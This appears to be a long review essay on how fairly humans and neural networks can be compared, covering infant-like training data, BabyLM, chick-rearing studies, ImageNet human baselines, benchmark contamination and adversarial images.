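A network trained on 1.5 million sharp photographs had a shape bias of 0.34. The version that aged four months per pass reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs (65.0% against 63.0%). At two months per pass, shape bias rose to 0.83 but accuracy fell by 4.3 points. At one month per pass, shape bias was 0.90, the same as for four-year-olds, while adults score 0.96.

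Shape bias leaves out every answer that fits neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gives 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 others has a shape bias of 0.75, although it names the shape on only 30% of the pictures. So it helps that Lu and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy on damaged images. At the strongest levels of noise, blur and bad weather, the version that aged two months per pass was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. It was three to four times as accurate on images damaged by heavy compression or missing pixels. As images of objects and faces became blurrier, its accuracy fell roughly as people's does, while the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed.

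The network design, the photographs and the learning rule were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the visual diet. To see which part mattered, the researchers trained networks on every combination of the three changes. Contrast alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone, 0.44 for blur and color together, and 0.85 for all three. Networks shown the simulated ages in random order relied on shape less than networks shown them in the right order, so the order had an effect beyond that of the degraded images.

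The importance of contrast helps explain why earlier studies, which changed only the blur, had mixed results. In 2021, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained networks on images that gradually went from blurry to sharp. By the end, networks trained on faces could still recognize blurry faces, but networks trained on objects had lost the ability to recognize blurry objects. They concluded that blurry vision in infancy is not enough to explain why adults recognize blurry objects. Also in 2021, Lev Kiar Avberšek, Astrid Zeman and Hans Op de Beeck added fine detail step by step during training. This raised accuracy on images that contained only coarse detail from 0% to 32%, but did not change how the networks represented normal images.

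The contrast filter may work partly because weak patterns carry much of an image's texture. Deleting them leaves a network early in training with little except shape to learn from. The result depends on how well the filter imitates an infant's eyesight, and Lu and colleagues call the filter an approximation. Unlike children, their networks also learned from shuffled, labeled photographs.

### When accuracy and likeness to primates diverge

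For years, networks that recognized objects more accurately also resembled primate vision more closely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this is no longer true. One of its measures is how well a network's units predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognizing objects. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity. As accuracy rose further, the predictions got worse.

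In a test of several hundred networks, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkey neurons only as well as a much less accurate network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks recognize objects in ways that primates don't. People playing an online game had marked the parts of each photograph that most helped them identify the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's answer. As accuracy rose, the match again improved at first and then fell sharply. Highly accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and even writing on the image. These clues are common in photographs from the internet, so using them raises the score on test photographs from the same source.

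When the researchers trained networks to rely on the regions people had marked, the networks also matched the monkey neurons better. The basic design can therefore support more primate-like vision, and Linsley and colleagues propose training on data closer to what animals see. But they haven't shown that internet photographs caused the decline. The networks differed in many ways, and among the more accurate ones, neither the training data nor any design feature explained which matched the neurons better. Lu and colleagues changed only what the networks saw in training, so their experiment is stronger evidence that this matters, although it measured behavior and not neurons.

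### Networks that learn from an infant's camera

Researchers can make a network's training data more like a child's experience by using video from head cameras worn by children. One collection, SAYCam, contains video of this kind from three children, recorded from about 6 to 32 months of age. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), it has 221, 141 and 137 hours from the three children, recorded for one or two hours a week. A newer collection, BabyView, has 868 hours from 34 children between about five months and five years old.

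These recordings cover only a small part of a childhood. At ten waking hours a day, 868 hours is about three months, while a five-year-old has been awake for more than 18,000 hours. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept only 138 of 478 hours of SAYCam video after removing clips in which the speech was unclear or did not fit the picture, whereas children get no such filtering.

In the newest results, models learned word meanings poorly. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained one kind of model to match pictures with text and another to write captions in *EgoBabyVLM*, using similar amounts of material from several sources. Each test question had two options and used words from the model's own training material, so unfamiliar vocabulary couldn't explain a low score. The researchers also rated how well the language in each source fits what is visible at that moment, from 0 (no better than random pairing)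 to 1.

| Training material | Fit between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on BabyView scored close to chance, which was 50%. To test whether the poor fit was to blame, Lin and colleagues gave the wrong captions to a growing share of the captioned photographs. The matching model's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2% when three quarters were wrong, and to chance when all of them were.

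How well the captions fit the images clearly matters, but the model still scored higher with three quarters of its captions wrong than the same kind of model did after training on BabyView. Either the speech in BabyView hardly ever describes what the camera shows, or something else about the recordings also makes learning harder. Their utterances are short, averaging five words, and their scenes are less varied than those in a photograph collection.

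Children learn to talk in surroundings like these, but they have more to learn from than a recording captures. A child feels the weight of a cup, pushes it off the table and notices where a parent is looking or pointing. Lin and colleagues list social cues and action among the things their models lack. Children's success therefore doesn't by itself show that they are better learners than the models. No children took the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 53.6%.

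Models do much better when the task is purely visual. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network called BabyZWM on BabyView. The network receives one complete video frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. That 10% reveals little about what things look like but a good deal about how they have moved, so the network has to learn what moves together.

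After training, the researchers can query the network without giving it any labeled examples. To find the edges of a cup, they move one small patch of the cup in the input and see which other pixels move in the network's prediction. Those pixels belong to the cup.

BabyZWM was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points is farther away. On a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves its support, it came close to 100% in nearly every category. The standard for a correct answer on this test was fairly low, however, because the predicted image only had to be closer to the real outcome than the starting image was.

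Another video model, V-JEPA2, also came close to 100% on most of the physics test after training on its usual large collection, but not after training on BabyView. The same childhood video can therefore lead to near-perfect or much weaker scores, depending on the learning method. A poor score after such training doesn't show that the video contained too little information.

Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from a single child, and it did about as well on most tasks. Its results were similar when it saw that child's video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within periods of a day or less. For this method and these tasks, adding more children and more hours helped little. But the researchers didn't test any people. They assumed that people would score nearly 100% on such everyday tasks and used specialized computer-vision systems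 as a stand-in.

Comparisons between networks trained on infant video and networks trained on internet video can also mix the effect of training data with the effect of network size. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compares networks trained on BabyView and SAYCam with networks trained on about 2 million and 22 million internet videos. The main part of the BabyView network has 86 million weights and the SAYCam network is similar in size, while the networks trained on internet video have about 632 million. It is safer to compare the two infant-video networks with each other, or the two internet-video networks with each other.

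### How many words a child hears

Estimates of how many words young children hear differ by up to a factor of five. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives about 50 million by age five, when children's grammar is much like an adult's. The study by Thamma and Heilbron is based on an estimate of 10 million in the first two to five years.

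The uncertainty is partly about which words to count. Adults in some communities, such as the Tsimane of Bolivia, rarely speak directly to young children. Bazin and colleagues also cite evidence that children learning English benefit much more from speech directed at them than from speech they overhear. Leaving out overheard conversation and television makes the count of words a child has heard much smaller.

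All of this is minor compared with the amount of text used to train a large language model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who heard 10 million words a year would need more than a million years to hear that many. So when a large model beats people on a test of vocabulary or general knowledge, the score is weak evidence of which of them learns more from each word.

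### What models learn from 100 million words

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a person encounters. Participants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The standard 100-million-word collection includes 28.4 million words of conversation with children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from an encyclopedia in simple English (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

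The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks." A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual people choose the right sentence nearly 90% of the time. The table also corrects each score for guessing with the formula for two options.

| Model or group | Words in the collection | BLiMP score | Corrected for guessing |
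|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 10 million | 81% | 62% |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 100 million | 86% | 72% |
| Best score among ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 73.1% | 46% |
| Best entry, May 2026 | 100 million | 80.8% | 62% |
| Individual people | – | nearly 90% | nearly 80% |

The May figure comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) and the September figure from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*.

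The 2026 scores are lower than those from 2024. A likely reason is that participants in 2024 could train their models on the same text as often as they liked. The leading 2026 entries were also competing on an average of nine measures, not on BLiMP alone. The rules now limit a model's total reading to ten times the size of the collection, because children don't hear the same conversations hundreds of times. The amount of text in a model's diet can therefore mean either the words in the collection or the words the model has read, counting repeats. Under the current rules, a model trained on the larger collection may still read a billion words, 20 times the estimate for a five-year-old.

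Other abilities are further from the human level. Yang and colleagues report that the ten leading entries trained on 10 million words scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored between 17% and 29% on a test of tracking objects as they move between boxes. That test had five options in 2025, which would put chance at 20%. According to Bazin and colleagues, models also do little better than chance on test items about how English forms questions, and increasing their training data from 10 million to 50 million words doesn't help.

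Making models' training data more like what children experience has had surprisingly little effect. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word group used no speech directed at children. Putting easy text before hard text hasn't consistently helped, and none of the models that also learned from pictures beat the organizers' baseline models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the most successful entries changed the model's design or what it had to predict.

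Bazin and colleagues infer that language models and children learn in different ways, because a model that learned like a child should benefit from training on the kind of language children hear. That is plausible, but transcripts omit the speaker's intonation and face and the object under discussion, which may be what makes speech to children useful. BLiMP may also be the wrong test for detecting a benefit, because it covers basic grammar that almost any text contains.

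Training on more text improves a model's basic grammar surprisingly little. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On broader language-understanding tasks, the small models remained behind both the Llama model and people. The difference in how much language people and models have been exposed to therefore distorts some comparisons more than others, and a single correction for "trillions of words" would be wrong for most tests.

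The amount of training text also affects how well a model can learn during a test. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models cannot reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, and they cite evidence that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A test that relies on instructions or examples may therefore understate what such a model knows, as direct questions did in Hu and Frank's study.

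### Raising chicks and networks in the same surroundings

Experimenters can control almost everything a newborn animal sees, which is impossible with a human baby. In a 2013 study, Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, hatched chicks and raised them in chambers where the only objects appeared on screens. During the first week, each chick saw a single virtual object that turned back and forth through an angle of 60 degrees. Young chicks imprint on such an object and try to stay near it, as they would with their mother.

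In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and another showed a different object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar one, even when its appearance had changed a lot. They had learned to recognize it from new angles after seeing only one object from a narrow range of views.

In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood gave networks the same visual experience as the chicks. They rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine, moved a virtual chick around inside and recorded what it would see. Then they trained vision transformers from scratch on these images. The networks received no labels at this stage and learned to form similar internal representations of images that appeared close together in time. They could then recognize the objects from new angles, as the chicks did. On this task, the transformers did not need far more data than the animals,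 despite their reputation for doing so.

A single object can provide a lot of data. If a chick is awake for 12 hours a day and takes in ten images a second, it sees 432,000 images in a day. These images have little variety, but they include many small changes in position and angle.

The chicks' and transformers' surroundings were more alike than their tests. A chick shows that it recognizes an object by walking toward it. For the transformers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of them with labeled images, which no chick receives. Another 2023 study, by Denizhan Pak, Donsuk Lee and the two Woods, removed this difference by using virtual agents that could move. The agents learned from rewards for curiosity in a copy of the chicks' chamber, then were tested as the chicks were, by which object they approached.

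Much like imprinted chicks, these agents came to prefer the familiar object, but they tended to recognize it only from familiar angles. Almost all of the chicks also recognized it from new angles. Although the machines in both studies had seen nearly the same things as the chicks, they matched the chicks in one study and did much worse in the other. The agents had a harder task because they had to learn both to see and to act on what they saw. Someone who knew only one of the studies could easily draw the wrong conclusion about machines in general.

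The method can also isolate the effect of order. In 2018, Samantha and Justin Wood raised some chicks with an object that moved smoothly and others with an object that moved jerkily. The chicks raised with jerky motion were worse at recognizing the object from new angles. Shuffling the images, which is standard when training networks on photographs, may therefore remove something that a newborn animal needs.

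Controlled rearing comes closer than any other method to giving an animal and a machine the same experience, but the match is imperfect. The virtual chick doesn't move exactly like a real one, so it sees somewhat different images, and it has no sense of touch or smell. The task is also narrow. Testing whether a chick recognizes one object after a week reveals little about how much of a person's score on a memory test comes from decades of seeing.

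### The contribution of evolution

Even a perfect match in lifetime experience would leave out what the animal inherited. A chick tends to approach and follow things before it has any visual experience, and its eyes and brain are already structured to suit the visible world. Natural selection produced these features over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a network with random weights isn't comparable to a newborn, and its training has to substitute for both evolution and childhood.

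The objection is strong, but the size of the genome limits how much it can explain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to specify the strength of each. Nor does the genome contain the vocabulary of English. People must inherit mostly a plan for building a brain that learns well.

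A short plan can still greatly reduce the learning needed. The principle that images close together in time probably show the same object takes one sentence to state, and it was enough for transformers to learn from the chicks' surroundings. So although the size of the genome limits how many facts evolution can pass on, it doesn't limit how much evolution can speed up learning.

Each new network also starts with designs and training methods that engineers have found to work over decades of trial and error. Lu and colleagues searched up to 48 combinations of three settings before choosing the versions they reported. BabyZWM has built-in procedures for finding objects and judging depth, and it scored much lower without them. Aw and colleagues compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have supplied, while the network learns the rest from video. A full account of a network's input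 would have to include this earlier trial and error, but nobody knows how to measure it in the same units as evolution.

Whether evolution should count as part of people's training depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that people learn more than a given network does from the same childhood experience, the two should have equal lifetime input, because people's inheritance is part of the learner, just as the network's design is. If the claim is that people have a better general method of learning, their inherited head start distorts the comparison, because a simpler method with a good starting point could do equally well.

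A model's success also supports a stronger conclusion than its failure. When transformers trained on what a chick sees recognize an object from new angles, their success proves that the task doesn't require an evolved brain. When the curious agents fail, another design might still succeed without any inherited knowledge. Bazin and colleagues draw the same distinction for language. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears have not shown that grammar can be learned without an inborn bias toward it, but their failures don't prove that such a bias is necessary.

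## Practice on the test task and prior exposure to its answers

Besides general experience, a learner can have practice on the test task itself. For each of WorM's ten tasks, Sikarwar and Zhang generated 86,400 training trials and 9,600 test trials of the same kind. At ten seconds per trial, a person would need 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, to complete the training for one task. The people in the older experiments instead followed instructions in ordinary lab studies, which rarely last more than a few hours.

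The training trials covered every condition evenly, so a network had been trained on every list length and every delay thousands of times before the test. It may therefore outscore people because of practice rather than better memory. Without any training, however, the network would only guess, while a person who had just read the instructions would do fairly well. It would be more informative to test the network after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trials and see when it reaches the human level. Sikarwar and Zhang suggest using less training data for change detection, where every network scored 100%.

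### Counting the examples a network needs

*On the visual analytic intelligence of neural networks* (Woźniak, Jónsson and colleagues, 2023) reports how many examples networks needed to match people on a visual puzzle. The solver sees six pictures, five of which share a geometric property such as vertical symmetry, and has to find the odd one out. Each of the 45 kinds of puzzle is based on a different property. In an earlier study, researchers had given one puzzle of each kind to Americans and to the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Amazon. The Munduruku solved 66.8% on average and American adults about 84.8%, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

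Woźniak and colleagues wrote a program that produces endless variations of each puzzle. After training, their best networks solved about 99% of the puzzles when each network specialized in one kind, and 97% when a single network handled all 45 kinds. The researchers warn that these figures are not directly comparable with the human ones, partly because the networks had many more examples. One network needed an average of 8,932 examples to reach the Munduruku level, and another needed 10,524.

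These counts appear to cover only one kind of puzzle. The training set for each kind contained 2,560 puzzles, and the first network went through it about three and a half times. Across all 45 kinds, that makes roughly 400,000 presentations, while each person saw 45 puzzles in total.

However, people had practiced outside the test. American and Munduruku children did about equally well, and Munduruku adults did no better than the children, but American adults scored 18 points above the Munduruku average. Woźniak and colleagues attribute the American adults' higher scores to education. An American adult who sees one puzzle about symmetry has probably had many geometry lessons at school, so a ratio of 8,932 examples to one exaggerates how quickly people learn.

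### Monkeys, people and networks on one memory task

Practice can also change which mistakes a learner makes. In *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023) used a task that other researchers had given to monkeys and people. The subject sees a series of images and judges whether the last one is the same as the first. Sometimes the last image repeats one from the middle of the series, and the correct answer is no. Monkeys were more likely to answer yes by mistake if the repeated image had appeared recently, but its position made no difference for people.

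Tsuda and colleagues trained recurrent networks on this task for 50,000 trials and tested them along the way. In a version with four images per trial, networks with 25 units were right 77.6% of the time after 20,000 trials and made the same kind of mistake as the monkeys. After 50,000 trials they were nearly always right, and the position of the repeated image no longer mattered, as with people. A researcher who stopped at 20,000 trials could have concluded that such networks have memory like a monkey's.

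Tsuda and colleagues suggest that monkeys and people may be at different points in the same learning process. If so, the number of trials is a poor measure of a learner's progress. They note that monkeys typically need months of training for lab tasks, including learning to sit still and look at a screen. People can hear the rules and take the test the same day, and they infer much of the rest, such as that a chair is for sitting on. The networks had "no life histories" before the task. Language probably lets people skip most of the practice, although the study didn't test this.

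How much a learner gains from a trial also depends on the feedback. When the researchers gave the networks a small reward for making the same kind of mistake as the monkeys, the networks learned the correct rule sooner, reaching 72.4% after 12,000 trials.

The networks' resemblance to monkeys may be superficial, though. A simple preference for recent images should produce mistakes regardless of the first image in the series, but the networks' mistakes depended heavily on that image. Nobody yet knows whether the monkeys' mistakes did too.

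### The human error rate on ImageNet

The best-known human baseline in image recognition, an error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, comes from one person. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues asked annotators to choose up to five of the 1,000 categories for each photograph. An answer was correct if one of the five matched the official label. The first annotator, who set the 5.1% baseline, practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images.

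A second annotator, who practiced on only 100 images and labeled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. GoogLeNet would have easily beaten a human baseline set by this person. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list. More practice with the list would have prevented many of these errors, even if the annotator's eyesight had stayed the same.

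A few months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first published result to surpass humans on this challenge. But the human error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so it has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, seven times the network's lead. The difference between the two annotators' error rates was larger than that margin.

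The choice of categories also favored the networks. Of the 1,000 categories, 118 are dog breeds (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). A network trains on about 1,300 photographs per category, while the annotators had 13 examples of each beside the test image. About 37% of the first annotator's errors involved confusing similar kinds of dog, monkey, snake or bird, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's.

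In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison with much better-prepared people. Five of the researchers trained on images with immediate feedback, wrote a guide to easily confused categories and consulted a dog-show judge. During the test they could look at 100 examples per category. They had only one guess per image, but any category that was in the picture counted as correct. The table compares their results with those of the best network in the study.

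| | All images | Without dogs | Objects only | Newly collected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 96.5% |

The dogs lowered the human score much more than the network's. Without them, the best person's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.3%, while the network's fell only from 4.5% to 4.0%. Person B went from just behind the network to just ahead. On objects, such as cups and nails, all five people beat the network. These error rates can't be compared directly with the 5.1% figure, which was scored differently.

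The new images in the last column were collected by carefully repeating the original process. People's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on them, but the networks' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points, even though the networks had trained on far more images than the people had. Much of what the networks learned was apparently specific to the original collection.

By 2022, the top models had passed the best of the five people overall, but not on objects. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one large network made on 20,000 ImageNet images. Of these, 298 were correct or debatable answers, or resulted from faulty labels. Accounting for them raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

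### Instructions and examples for language models

In comparisons with language models, people sometimes have more preparation than the models. In the sentence "The dogs that the girl near the trees feeds bark," a reader choosing between "bark" and "barks" has to connect the verb to "dogs" across a clause with its own subject and verb. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that language models handled such nested sentences less reliably than people did, and performed worse than chance in the hardest cases.

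In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, first released in 2022, Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and training, while the models were given only the test sentences. He gave Chinchilla, a large language model, a short prompt with a few examples, which was much less than the people's training. With this prompt, Chinchilla did better than the people and handled more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen. When Lampinen reanalyzed the human data, he found that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

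A handful of examples can't teach a model English grammar, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed from its training text. The examples mainly made clear what the test required. WorM's 86,400 trials, by contrast, taught the networks the whole task. Later models need less help. Gašper Beguš and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, could diagram sentences with nested clauses, which requires analyzing the structure and not just choosing a verb.

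A similar problem affects the n-back test, where *n* is the number of letters the subject must look back. One study concluded from GPT-3.5's poor results that the model had a working-memory limit of about three items, much like people. Hu and Lewis (2024) offered another explanation in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* They made models name the earlier letter before judging whether it matched, so a wrong answer would show which letter the model had used.

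The weakest model named the right letter only 9% of the time on the 2-back task. It nearly always named the letter one place back instead, so it was doing the 1-back task almost perfectly. Feedback didn't help, as the model never got two in a row right when given ten short practice sequences with corrections. If a person made such regular mistakes, a psychologist would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions.

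A stronger model started with the right task but drifted toward 1-back about halfway through the list. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more answers they replaced, the more often the model continued with 1-back answers. Its own mistakes had apparently served as misleading examples. This could also explain some of the false matches that Hou and colleagues found in their n-back test.

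The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. On 10-back, it judged 71.9% of letters correctly, but always answering "different" would score 66.7%, because only 8 of the 24 letters in each list were matches. When Hu and Lewis first showed the model worked examples of every version from 1-back to 10-back, its 10-back score rose to 84.8%. The memory load was the same, so the lower score had understated what the model could do.

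More human-like preparation didn't always help. People usually practice on a few short sequences and get feedback before the real test. When Hu and Lewis prepared Llama this way, its accuracy at naming the right letter on 3-back fell from 93% to 62%. Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that people and models understand the task equally well. Checking understanding separately is safer, for example by looking at which letter a model retrieves.

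### When the answers are in the training data

Contamination means that test questions or their solutions were in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers, as a student could after seeing a leaked exam. Melanie Mitchell's essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* distinguishes this from a subtler problem, in which a model has seen many similar questions and applies familiar patterns instead of reasoning more generally.

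Researchers have several ways to look for contamination:

- Text overlap: they search the training data for long runs of words from the test. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3. This requires access to the data, and it misses translations and paraphrases.
- Completion: they give a model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word. A failure proves little, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question.
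- Question order: they compare the probability a model assigns to the test file in its published order with the probability of shuffled versions. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order. If that order beats all of 99 random shuffles, the odds of this happening by luck are 1 in 100.
- Dates: they compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. A sudden drop is suspicious, unless the newer questions are harder.

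None of these methods measures how many points a model gained. To estimate that, researchers write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new problems modeled on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to lose more. But many of the leading models did almost as well on the new problems, even though they may well have seen some of the old ones.

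Another approach is to alter a question so that a memorized answer no longer works. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did this with puzzles such as "if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to?" They shuffled the alphabet and showed the solver the new order. People still did well, but the GPT models of the time did much worse, which suggested that the models relied on familiar sequences.

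Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the altered puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of that generation did badly. When GPT-4 could use computer code to count, it solved the altered puzzles as well. A drop on altered questions is therefore evidence of memorization only if the alteration hasn't made the task harder in some other way. Testing people on both versions helps but doesn't rule out that added difficulty, since a task that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

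SWE-bench tests how well models repair real errors in public software projects. The projects and their repairs are on the internet, where developers of language models collect training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models the written description of an error, without access to the project's files, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% correct for projects in the benchmark and 53% for projects outside it. Some descriptions hint at the file, and well-known projects may be easier to guess, but a gap of 23 points is hard to explain without some memorization.

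In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks. Every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the task descriptions. OpenAI had also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected working repairs. So memorization could raise a model's score and faulty tests could lower it, but the size of each effect couldn't be determined from the score alone.

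Test answers can also influence a score when no model has trained on them, because researchers choose which models to keep by looking at their test results. Hardt and Recht describe an extreme case in which someone fills in 100 answer sheets at random for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, keeps the sheets that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. The combined answers will score about 57%, although random guessing would average 50% on new questions. The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of sheets to questions.

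In practice, this seems to do less damage than the calculation suggests. Networks that scored higher on the original ImageNet test also scored higher on newly collected images, although all of them lost accuracy. If years of selection had mainly favored lucky networks, the newest ones should have lost their lead on the new images.

People can be exposed to test items too. Three of the five people in the study by Shankar and colleagues had helped correct the labels of the test images. They stayed away from the images for six months, and the team added two people who had never seen the images. Those two, D and E in the table, scored 95.7% and 97.2%, so the high human scores didn't depend on remembering the images.

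### When human knowledge makes up for a model's practice

People's prior knowledge can be fairly compared to a model's training if it covers the same skill. Nobody needs to study 1,300 photographs to recognize a cup in an experiment, because everyone has already seen thousands of cups. A network's training on cups partly makes up for its lack of that experience. Most people have no comparable experience with rare dog breeds, so a dog-show judge would be a better match for the network than an ordinary volunteer.

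In WorM, people's prior knowledge offsets only part of the networks' practice. People already know how to see shapes, follow arrows and judge symmetry, but few have practiced updating eight markers in their heads. A researcher could separate visual knowledge from task practice by first training a network on unrelated images, then counting how many memory trials it needs. Giving people several days of practice on the tasks would also narrow the gap in practice.

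On exams, the right human comparison group depends on what the model was trained on. A medical student and a language model may both have read the textbooks, and the exam is supposed to measure that knowledge. A model that has also trained on thousands of past questions should be compared with students who have worked through past papers. If the model has seen this year's answers, no legitimate preparation gives students the same advantage. The model then has to be tested on new questions, because comparing it with better-prepared students would not show what it can do without those answers.

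## Matching the test conditions, and when the raw score should stand

New questions stop a model from repeating old answers, but people and models can still take the same test under very different conditions. For example, a network receives the exact value of every pixel in a picture, while a person sees only what the screen can display and the eye can resolve. Firestone proposes giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each side so that both versions test the same ability.

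### Giving the machine human limits

Eyesight matters a great deal for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make a network answer wrongly. The attacker might change thousands of pixels in a photograph of a cat by tiny amounts, so that the network answers "dog" while people see no change. Some researchers took this as evidence that networks process images in an alien way, but Firestone points out that some of these changes are too small for an ordinary screen to show. A typical screen has 256 levels of brightness for each color, so if the attacker changes a pixel by a third of a level, the screen may round the change away, and the person never sees the altered picture.

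In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes to images that would still fool them. Altered pictures of cats had doglike features that people could see, and people shown the pictures for only a moment called them dogs. Part of the apparent difference between people and networks had therefore come from the eye and not from later processing. It is hard to say how large a part, because the changes also had to fool several networks at once, and such changes may look more meaningful to people even without the retina model.

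### Giving people the machine's limits

Some networks confidently label patterns that look like nonsense to people, such as gray bars that a network calls a crossword puzzle. A person would say "gray bars," but the network has to pick one of its 1,000 labels.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, placed a similar restriction on people. They showed 200 participants 48 of these patterns, each with the network's label and a label from a random pattern in the set, and asked which one the network had chosen. Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. In a harder version with all 48 labels on the screen, 88% still beat chance.

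Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that participants needed very few matches to count toward that 88%. Someone who guesses blindly among 48 labels will match the network about once in 48 trials, so two matches were enough to count as beating chance. The scoring rule also counted half of the people with a single match. Under that rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the network. None of the 335 people who saw all 48 labels matched the network on even half of the patterns.

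Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. One group chose between the network's label and three random ones. For another group, the three alternatives were labels that the researchers judged to fit the pattern about as well as the network's. When the network called a glowing orange curve a volcano, for example, this group's alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The table shows the results of both studies, with a rough correction for guessing.

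| Labels on offer | Agreement with the network | Chance level | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's choice and a random label | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Network's choice and three random labels | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Network's choice and three similar labels | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

People could often rule out a label that was obviously wrong, but they rarely saw the object the network had named. The network had picked "volcano" with over 99% confidence even though the lighter, the missile and the table lamp were all among its 1,000 labels. The two-label test gave people a much easier choice than the network had, and this produced much of the agreement. Dujmović and colleagues picked their alternatives by eye, which biases the test against agreement, so the fairest figure probably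 lies between theirs and the 48%.

### The smallest recognizable crop

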